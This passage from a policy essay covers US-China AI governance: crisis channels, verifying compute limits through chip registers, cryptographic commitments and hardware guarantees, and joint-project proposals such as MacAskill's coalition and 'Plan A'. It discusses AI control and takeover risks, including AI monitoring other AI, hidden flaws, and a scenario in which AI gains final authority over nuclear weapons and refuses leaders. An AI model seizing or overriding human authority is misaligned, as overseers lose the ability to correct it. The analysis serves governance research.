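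These silences had political causes. China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest Pelosi's visit, including meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren take as their model. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain regular, narrow dialogues that both sides value. But a government may suspend talks as punishment because the other side values them.

Staffing the AI channel with civilians and using it routinely might make it less attractive as a bargaining tool. Karson and Koh think similar fears on both sides would protect it most, because a government that expects to need the channel won't want to close it. There is some evidence of such fears. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of technology escaping control. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both governments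 want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that Chinese officials doubt whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

A notice can also work when nobody replies. The designers of the 1963 hotline chose text, and a printed message reaches the officer on duty even if his leaders have forbidden him to answer it. The AI channel should work the same way, so that a warning from Washington gives the hospital's technicians what they need to stop the agent before any official in Beijing decides whether to acknowledge it. That would be enough for an accident outside a crisis. During a blockade of Taiwan, however, the technicians might have orders to distrust anything from the United States, including the command to stop the agent.

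## Limits on AI development that rivals could verify

States often can't test the claims they receive through an incident channel. An agreement to limit AI development would need firmer evidence, because a state that held back while its rival secretly continued could lose its independence. Verification refers to the methods each party uses to check that the others comply.

Governments could agree to limit how much computing power goes into training a single AI system, how much AI research AI systems may do themselves, or what armies may use AI for. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

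### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to help attack it. In 2020, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this trade-off between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. Harack and colleagues, who build on their work, mention Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets.

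The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets can block an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a state gains 60 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught. By the same arithmetic as for threatened sabotage, inspections must catch at least 60% of cheating to deter it. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to each state before counting the secrets that inspectors learn. If inspections that catch 60% reveal secrets worth 30, both states refuse. If a better method catches just as much but reveals secrets worth 10, both accept. Most research on AI verification aims to reduce the secrets that inspections reveal.

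Inspecting an AI data centre could expose important secrets, because a single site may hold a company's best algorithms and an army's plans. A complete list of a country's data centre locations would help inspectors, but it would also give rivals targets for the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check and seal data centres built into shipping containers before an army moves them to secret locations, much as it moves missiles on trucks.

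Another difficulty is that a state can easily show that it has a data centre but can hardly show that it has no others.

### The "dead zone" and the cartel

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. As the editors summarize it, nuclear technology has visible facilities and occupies a narrow niche, whereas AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often work the same way. Software that plans routes for delivery vans can also plan them for ammunition trucks. Inspectors would therefore need access to a state's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

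Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would avoid this problem because it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. This would be true of a secret government laboratory, but the organizations now closest to superintelligence are companies that sell their most capable models to the public, and a training run for a product looks much like one for something more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger on scale, because very large training runs need very large data centres. The dead zone is probably a bigger obstacle to limits on weapons than to limits on training.

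Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI distinguishable from civilian ones, rather than trying to control AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and help cover compliance costs, and companies outside the cartel could lose access to valuable markets.

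Such standards could make some misunderstandings less likely. If American military systems carried a recognizable mark, Chinese investigators would have less reason to mistake a company's runaway agent for a military attack. But an unmarked system might still be military, because a state planning a surprise attack would want its weapons to look civilian. It could remove a watermark from a copy of a program much more easily than it could disguise special hardware. Commercial incentives also do little to restrain a defence ministry. The cartel would have to include Chinese companies, but the United States already denies them its best chips and so has less left to threaten them with.

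### Knowing where the chips are

Limits on training are easier to check because training needs physical chips. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, it helps to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting systems can do.

A chip register would start at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few companies could follow each new chip from production through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

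A chip could help to prove its location by replying to coded messages from servers at known places, which would time the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that returns within a millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

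The United States has its own reason to develop such checks, which is to enforce its controls on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. It says that all of these could be in place within about a year and that they could also help to monitor a future international agreement. That is technically plausible, but China may not readily trust tools that the United States developed to keep chips away from it.

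Governments would also need to find the chips that companies have already sold. The research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Governments would still need to know which buildings hold the chips, and Epoch had identified the sites of only 15% of them.

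Site inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre and compare their numbers with the register. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites several precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. No member has used this right, perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. Routine inspections may therefore do more good than a right that governments hesitate to use.

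### Accounting for compute

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can work out how much it could have computed. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and its owner gets 40% of that speed in practice. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the site performs

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 10^{26}$$

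operations in a month. If the owner hides 5% of the chips, those 5,000 can still perform about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

Whether that matters depends on where the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for international agreements, and the thresholds for the strictest bans they list range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations for a single training run.

| Limit on one training run | Time for all 100,000 chips to reach it | Time for 5,000 hidden chips to reach it |
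|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 7 hours | 6 days |
| $10^{25}$ | 3 days | 2 months |
| $10^{27}$ | 10 months | 16 years |

The middle column also shows how fast a state could abandon an agreement. If the limit is $10^{25}$, a state that keeps its chips can break it within three days of deciding to. Inspectors who visit once a year would learn of the breach too late, which is why many proposals include continuous monitoring.

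An owner who declares every chip can still hide computing by underreporting how heavily the chips are used. If a site runs at 42% of its top speed and the owner reports 40%, the hidden computing equals 5% of the declared total. Power meters offer only a rough check on such reports. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. Software that also uses data from networks and processors has recognized training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

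Random checks of registered chips can't detect forbidden work on unregistered ones. If a site has 100,000 registered chips, 5,000 of them are doing forbidden work, and each chip keeps a log that its owner can't falsify, inspectors who examine 60 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one offender. If those 5,000 chips are missing from the register, inspectors can examine every registered chip and find nothing. But Harack and colleagues note that because the world's supply of chips is finite, every chip a state accounts for reduces the maximum size of any secret project it could be running.

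### Checking a computation without reading it

Chip logs raise the trade-off again, since a full record of a training run would reveal the owner's methods. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. While the system trains, the hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment" to the code and data it uses. This is a short string that reveals nothing about them, but would no longer match if anybody changed them afterwards.
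2. The owner later takes the encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The commitments show that these are the true records.
3. The other side's tests run on the records there, for example to check the amount of computing or look for forbidden training data.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The tests may have to be secret too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which might itself contain such knowledge. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also train its system to pass them. A human inspector would remember what she saw, so it may be safer to have a program run the tests. Both sides can inspect every line of the program to confirm that it reveals only the results.

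The AI chips themselves could produce the commitments. Some of Nvidia's recent chips support "confidential computing", which lets someone run a program on private data and prove the result to others without showing them the data. But no one can fully check the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector couldn't rule out that Americans had hidden a function in an Nvidia chip.

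The alternative is to put simpler devices on the cables between the chips and record cryptographic commitments to all the traffic. These devices don't need the most advanced factories, so rivals could make them together or test them thoroughly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification, including both kinds of hardware and the rerunning of declared work. If the layers are independent, a cheat who defeats one must still get past the others.

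### Flexible hardware guarantees

The methods described so far detect a violation after it has begun. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss hardware that could also prevent one. A second, simpler processor would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitor what goes in and out. It could prove how the owner had used the chip, or block a forbidden computation. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the processor's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

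This hardware is meant to support strategic stability by assuring each state that no rival would use its own chips to pull decisively ahead. It is also meant to assure each state that a rival's AI would not threaten its independence or its nuclear deterrent.

If the assurances worked, they would address the commitment problem directly, because hardware that limited what a rising state could later do would make part of its promise of restraint binding. These limits would also raise the value of continued peace, which a hotline does little to change.

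It is easier to write a rule that preserves the balance of power than one that protects a deterrent. To preserve the balance of power, chips could be built so that they can't be used in training runs above an agreed size. Protecting a deterrent is much harder because the hardware would have to detect what a computation was for, and a program that finds submarines in sonar recordings isn't very different from one that finds whales.

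Each state would also have to trust the hardware. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to distrust an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor, with the device locking itself whenever the two disagree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they took apart one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

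The greatest political obstacle is that some of the proposed hardware could be switched off remotely. In some designs, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. If an army's systems ran on such chips, a rival that controlled the licences could disarm it by withholding them, which would give that rival a strong incentive to strike first. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would prevent this, but if approval had to be unanimous, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot turn off a reactor remotely. States will probably accept hardware that reports on them long before they accept hardware that a foreign government can disable.

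### Hidden sites and scattered chips

Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip about as fast as those in the compute example) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

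The 5,000 hidden chips in the example would draw about 5 megawatts, so satellites might well miss them. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, one draft treaty they examine would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what anyone could detect from outside.

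A developer could also spread the work over many small sites. Start-ups have already trained modest models on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet, and in one case the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Scattering the work defeats satellite monitoring and makes limits on the connections between chips less useful. It is less effective against a register of numbered chips, because a chip stays on the list wherever it goes. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training will work well, so they design their checks for small data centres as well as large ones.

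Chips that a state hid before the agreement remain the weak point. Informants may expose them when technical monitoring can't, since someone has to install them, repair them and pay the electricity bill. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects, and suggests rewards and asylum for informants and their families. This might work unevenly, because an engineer in China would probably take a greater risk by informing than one in California. American officials might then suspect that only their own side had to obey the limit.

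### Better algorithms and automated research

A limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. The 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026 averages about 2.5-fold a year. After little more than three years at that rate, the 5,000 hidden chips could do as much as all 100,000 can do now. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would bring it closer to the amount of computing that fits in a site inspectors can't find.

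Developers can also work around a limit on training. Ansari describes a company that trains a very large system, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Letting a system use more computation when it answers can also make it more capable without more training.

An agreement meant to last would therefore have to restrict research, which is harder to observe. According to Scher, about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody knows how to find every group of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier eventually need enough computing power to attract attention. These researchers are also few, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide.

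Scher lists 28 possible methods for checking compliance with limits on research, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and AI programs that read a company's code and report only violations. Some are not ready and others may be undesirable. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is also of little use for predicting research by a government that breaks the agreement itself, since its researchers would not risk arrest.

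Automation makes limits on research harder to verify because a program that can do research is easy to copy, and a small one might run on a home computer. However, few people would object to inspectors reading everything an AI writes during its research, though they would object strongly if the researcher were human. A ban on fully automated research would probably be easier to verify than a ban on human research, as long as the best automated researchers need large data centres. It would also give both sides a clearer version of the red line that MAIM's supporters want.

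### What is ready in 2026

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware methods in April 2026. The table gives his ratings for the main ones.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and can't be continuous |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registers | Near-term | Miss chips that nobody registered |
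| Location checks by software | Near-term | A determined state might fake the replies |
| Confidential computing, to the standard a treaty needs | Needs research | Companies didn't design it to resist great powers |
| Compute meters on chips, proof of training, flexible guarantees | Need research | Would take years to develop and install |
| Training runs that several governments must unlock together | Speculative | No prototype |

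The verification methods a treaty most needs tend to be the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that compute meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun when he wrote, they would be common between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, and a register that depends on a few foreign factories would miss them. American export controls give China a reason to make its own chips sooner, so they may be weakening the supply chain that verification would rely on.

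The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown that organizations can inspect a program together and run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks confidential computing is already good enough for checking ordinary commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Harack and colleagues say the devices for network cables might take only several months of concentrated work to build, although nobody yet knows how much they would cost or how hard they would be to install everywhere. If governments wanted an agreement soon, these devices would be a better investment than new chips.

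An agreement signed in 2027 would have to depend mainly on inspectors, registers and power meters. These might be enough to enforce a limit of $10^{27}$ operations, which 5,000 hidden chips would need 16 years to reach, but would not be enough for a limit of $10^{24}$, which the same chips could reach in six days. Yet a government that fears losing control of AI will want to lower the limit towards $10^{24}$ as algorithms improve.

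## Placing advanced AI under shared authority

If rival states built superintelligence together, or handed the work to a body that none of them controlled, none would have to rely on the others' promises not to exploit a lead. Some writers therefore think limits on AI development are not enough, and that stability requires changing who owns or governs the most advanced systems. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946.

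### The plans of 1946

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a report by a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member. The consultants thought that inspectors could never reliably catch cheating if countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants and promised not to make bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries only the safe work, such as medical research. Inspectors would then not have to work out what an enrichment plant was for, because any that the authority didn't run would be a violation.

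The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have theirs, and that government would need time to produce bombs. According to a history from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He wanted violators to be punished swiftly, without permanent members of the Security Council being able to veto the punishment. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries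 ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The talks were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Why they failed, and what could recur

The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their monopoly in exchange for a promise they could not yet check. The same dispute could arise over AI, because a country that moved its best models into a joint project would still have engineers who knew how to build more.

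Stalin also had little reason to accept. His scientists were already working on a bomb, and he could expect Western countries to outvote him in the new authority. China is much closer to the United States in AI today than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946, so it may be even less willing to give up its own programme.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, found that support for the plans of the 1940s was sometimes "tenuous and cynical". They expect secrecy to be important in future attempts too, and perhaps harmful. They also argue that governments are more likely to take such a radical plan seriously, as they did in the 1940s, when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. In 1946 everyone had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. The AI incidents of 2026 destroyed no cities, though they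 frightened companies into pausing some of their work.

Spreading facilities among countries, a safeguard proposed for nuclear plants in 1946, would work less well for AI because it would give other countries much less warning of a seizure's consequences. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have had to make a bomb, but one that seized a data centre holding a finished superintelligence might be able to use it the same day.

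Some experts reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that AI which is dangerous but easy to obtain might need rules more like those for genetic engineering. An international monopoly would then make sense only as long as advanced AI needs huge data centres.

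The nuclear rules that followed were weaker than the 1946 plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them. As RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out, governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

### Who would build, decide and benefit

Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly modelled on the 1946 plans. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a joint project of mostly democratic countries, which he describes in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought. In another January 2026 note for Forethought, he proposes a global convention on the intelligence explosion. In July the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: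 Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China govern AI together.

| Design | Who builds | Who decides | Who benefits | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International monopoly | One agency | All member states | All member states | Tool |
| MacAskill's joint project | Companies hired by a US-led coalition | The US on most matters, a larger majority on major ones | Investors, and countries that stop training advanced models | Mostly a tool |
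| MacAskill's convention | Whoever was building before | Governments that agree to pause, with the US the strongest | Depends on the treaties | Left open |
| Plan A | Existing companies in monitored data centres | The US and China | Everyone, through access to AI and shared wealth | Tool until about 2040, then partly a successor |

A monopoly that included every major power would do the most to solve the commitment problem, because no single member would own the growing power. But it would also be the hardest to set up. Rendall and colleagues expect it to face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. MacAskill adds that the Security Council could paralyse a project led by the United Nations, and that such a project would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

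### A joint project led by the United States

MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and eventually build superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above $10^{27}$ operations. MacAskill hopes that a monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, even for a few months at a time.

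The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would share 15%, and countries that agree not to train advanced models would share 10%. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

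The United States might have more power than these figures show. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough for a two-thirds majority. The only remaining check in the voting rules would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out.

His physical safeguards are stronger. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. If it proved technically possible, the project would also encrypt its AI models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. These safeguards would make it harder for Washington to seize the project once AGI had been built. But a spy or a frightened leader could also use any of the switches to stop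 the project. If each of the nine governments had a 2% chance a year of wrongly using its switch, there would be about a 17% chance each year that at least one did.

The joint project would ease the commitment problem among its members but could make it worse for outsiders. MacAskill would encourage China to join later, because he doubts Washington would accept it as a founder. Countries that stayed out but stopped training advanced models would receive cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. China would have to believe this promise from a coalition trying to get decisively ahead. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

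*AGI and World Government* (2026), which Rose Hadshar co-wrote for Forethought, explains what outsiders might fear from an AGI project. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a rival system, which would in effect make it a world government even though nobody had set one up. The paper warns that this prospect could lead countries outside the project to steal its models, attack it or cut corners on safety.

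MacAskill would make the arrangement temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with a temporary agreement, in 1964, and the United States later accepted a smaller share of the votes. But AGI might let the project's largest member act without the others' consent, whereas satellites did not make the United States strong enough to ignore its partners.

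### A convention while threats still work

MacAskill's convention would start earlier, before anyone had built superintelligence. A panel of experts would use technical tests and economic data to judge when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to pause advanced AI development for a month once the panel judged that one had begun. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital minds.

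The timing is meant to help with the commitment problem. Before an intelligence explosion has gone far, rivals can still threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the leading country has reason to bargain. MacAskill suggests the treaties could include means of enforcement, for example by moving later AI development into an international project. Without these, the United States might ignore the treaties once it was strong enough.

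The convention could also create a new danger. Governments can't now tell when their last chance for a preventive attack has come, but they would all learn it at the same time from an official announcement that the intelligence explosion had begun. If the talks then went badly, a country that was falling behind would know it had only a few weeks left to act.

A month is also a long time if the leader is only a few weeks ahead, and MacAskill accepts that the plan would not work if superintelligence arrived within days. But the plan would require much less from Washington than a permanent joint project would. Even if nobody declared that the threshold had been reached, the preparations would give governments draft agreements to use in a crisis.

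### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. Existing companies continue to build AI there, up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when AI is roughly as capable as the most brilliant people, and millions or billions of copies work on making a superintelligence safe.

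Plan A addresses the commitment problem by preventing either side from getting far ahead. China is currently behind, so a guaranteed tie would improve its position. The United States would give up a possible victory for more time and a lower risk of disaster. Alexander admits that the scenario assumes wise American leadership, while everyone else acts in their own interests. This is a large assumption, given President Trump's refusal to slow AI down.

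Equal AI would not guarantee equal power either. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow about nine times as much as China's over ten years. In the scenario, the two governments respond by restricting AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. Their agreement about chips would then expand to cover the whole economy, and they would have many more things to argue over.

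An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan doesn't explain how to settle such arguments. Each side could destroy the other's most valuable data centres, but has few options between complaining and doing that. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This gap is serious, but the two governments could fill it with an arbitration panel and smaller penalties, such as a temporary cut in a country's share of new chips.

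China might also refuse the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign supervision. He is right that being able to verify China's compliance with an agreement wouldn't make China want one. Still, Chinese leaders could prefer the deal if they came to think that the alternative was an American superintelligence.

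A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that AI companies would stay private in such a world. If politicians believed that superintelligence was near and dangerous, they would probably nationalize the companies before making a deal with China. Nationalization could make the deal easier to negotiate, but it would also put each country's AI under a single chain of command.

### The handover

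Plan A treats AI as a tool for most of the 2030s. Guards and monitoring systems would keep it inside secure data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch it. Around 2040, once people were very confident that AI was safe, governments would give it final authority over nuclear weapons and the enforcement of the agreement. Presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy. If one of them tried to launch a nuclear attack or seize total power, the AI would refuse.

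An AI under shared authority that enforced agreements between two countries would solve the commitment problem as a court does for people who sign a contract. Neither country would need to trust the other, because a third party stronger than both would enforce the promise. But both would have to trust the third party, and a mistake that nobody had noticed by 2040 might be impossible to correct. Enforcement could also expand into policymaking. An AI that may stop a coup has to decide what counts as one, and a president who disagreed with its ruling on emergency powers might have nowhere to appeal.

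*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humanity could probably survive the harm done with AI tools, but that systems that stopped being passive tools could permanently disempower people. The agreement would therefore bar everyone from building superintelligence for now. MacAskill, by contrast, mostly assumes that a board of governments can continue to set the AI's goals, though his project includes testing for loss of control.

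### Checks on a power nobody can resist

In their 2024 article "Bounding Superpowers", political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh argue that people would have to restrain a superintelligence with the kinds of checks that republics place on rulers. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that such a system "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". No human ruler has had that much power, so good intentions would be an even weaker safeguard than usual.

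Deudney had developed the underlying theory in his book *Bounding Power*. According to Deudney, people are in danger from their enemies under anarchy and from their own ruler under hierarchy. Republics try to avoid both dangers by having several centres of power that restrain each other. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, gives the example of ancient Rome, which the historian Polybius thought was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each block the others.

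A single world project could end the rivalry between states but leave everyone vulnerable to abuse by its managers. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* considers a case in which the head of an American superintelligence programme tries to seize power. The AI could defeat an army the president sent to the data centres, and the head could ignore an order from Congress to hand over control. Under a world project, there would also be no foreign country to help the opposition or take in refugees.

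A republican version of the project would therefore have to divide power before the AI became strong. One group could build the system, another could test it, and several governments could hold the keys needed to run it. MacAskill's draft treaty would partly achieve this by forbidding the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. But a founding document alone would not be enough, because in MacAskill's version the same American majority could choose the managers and make most of the decisions.

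These checks would work best on people who use AI as a tool. Restraining an AI successor would be much harder, because a judge can review a decision only if she can understand it. If a superintelligence's reasons were too complicated for any person to follow, people would need other AI systems to examine them. Those systems would have to be capable enough to find a problem and different enough not to share it. A single project using a single method seems unlikely to produce them.

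### The case for several projects

Independent projects could notice each other's mistakes and resist each other's abuses, but each project adds another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose a careful project has a 10% chance of producing a system with a dangerous hidden flaw, racing raises this to 30%, and flaws in different projects are independent. The table uses these invented numbers to show the chance of disaster.

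| What it takes to cause a disaster | One careful project | Three careful projects | Three racing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flawed system is enough | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| Most of the systems must be flawed | 10% | 3% | 22% |
| Every system must be flawed | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |

One careful project would be safest if a single flawed system could overpower the rest, but three careful projects would be much safer than one if sound systems could contain a flawed one. Racing could cancel this benefit, as the middle row shows. A shared flaw could also cancel it, and is likely if the projects copy each other's methods.

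*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives another argument for having several AI systems rather than one. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to treat them well. A single AI that ruled everyone would lack that incentive and would behave like a rational autocrat. It would still have a reason not to ruin people, because it would benefit from what they produced, but only while they produced something it wanted.

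The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that centralization is also a poor way to compete with China, because an authoritarian government is already good at concentrating power but can't copy a system of many independent centres without losing control. The argument is persuasive about which kind of society to protect, but less so about whether that society would win a race, since an authoritarian government might need only one successful project.

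The best compromise is probably several independent projects under a common limit, which would keep the checks they place on each other and reduce the pressure to race. Plan A comes fairly close to this, because it keeps rival companies and has their AI systems monitor each other. It would also make research public, so that nobody could hide a breakthrough or give a model secret loyalties. But open research would spread flawed methods as well as good ones, and would help anyone running a secret project on the 1.5% of chips inspectors had missed.

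### States outside the leading group

About 90% of the computing power for advanced AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) recommends that other countries develop advanced AI together. It argues that if they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can steal their data, withhold its best models or demand unfavourable terms. If they avoid those systems, they may become weaker than countries that use them.

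Some of these countries have more influence than their computing power suggests. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and Japan and South Korea also have essential suppliers. MacAskill suggests they could form a coalition before approaching Washington, and threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China or build their own AGI. He thinks mild demands might succeed even if the threats weren't very believable.

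Most countries have no such leverage. MacAskill's plan would split the 10% of equity reserved for cooperative countries half equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 50 million people would get roughly 0.06%. That could be worth a lot of money if AI made the world much richer, but it would give the country almost no say. In Plan A, other countries are observers with little voting power. They get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander calls including them "a nice gesture", because he thinks no other country can do much with AI.

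Russia, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, but none of them is a founder in MacAskill's plan or an equal partner in Plan A. If a joint project threatened to make their weapons useless, they would face the same shift in power that the project had prevented among its members. They might accept money and access to AI as compensation, but they would have more reason to trust the project if they could inspect its data centres and help decide when to raise the ceiling.
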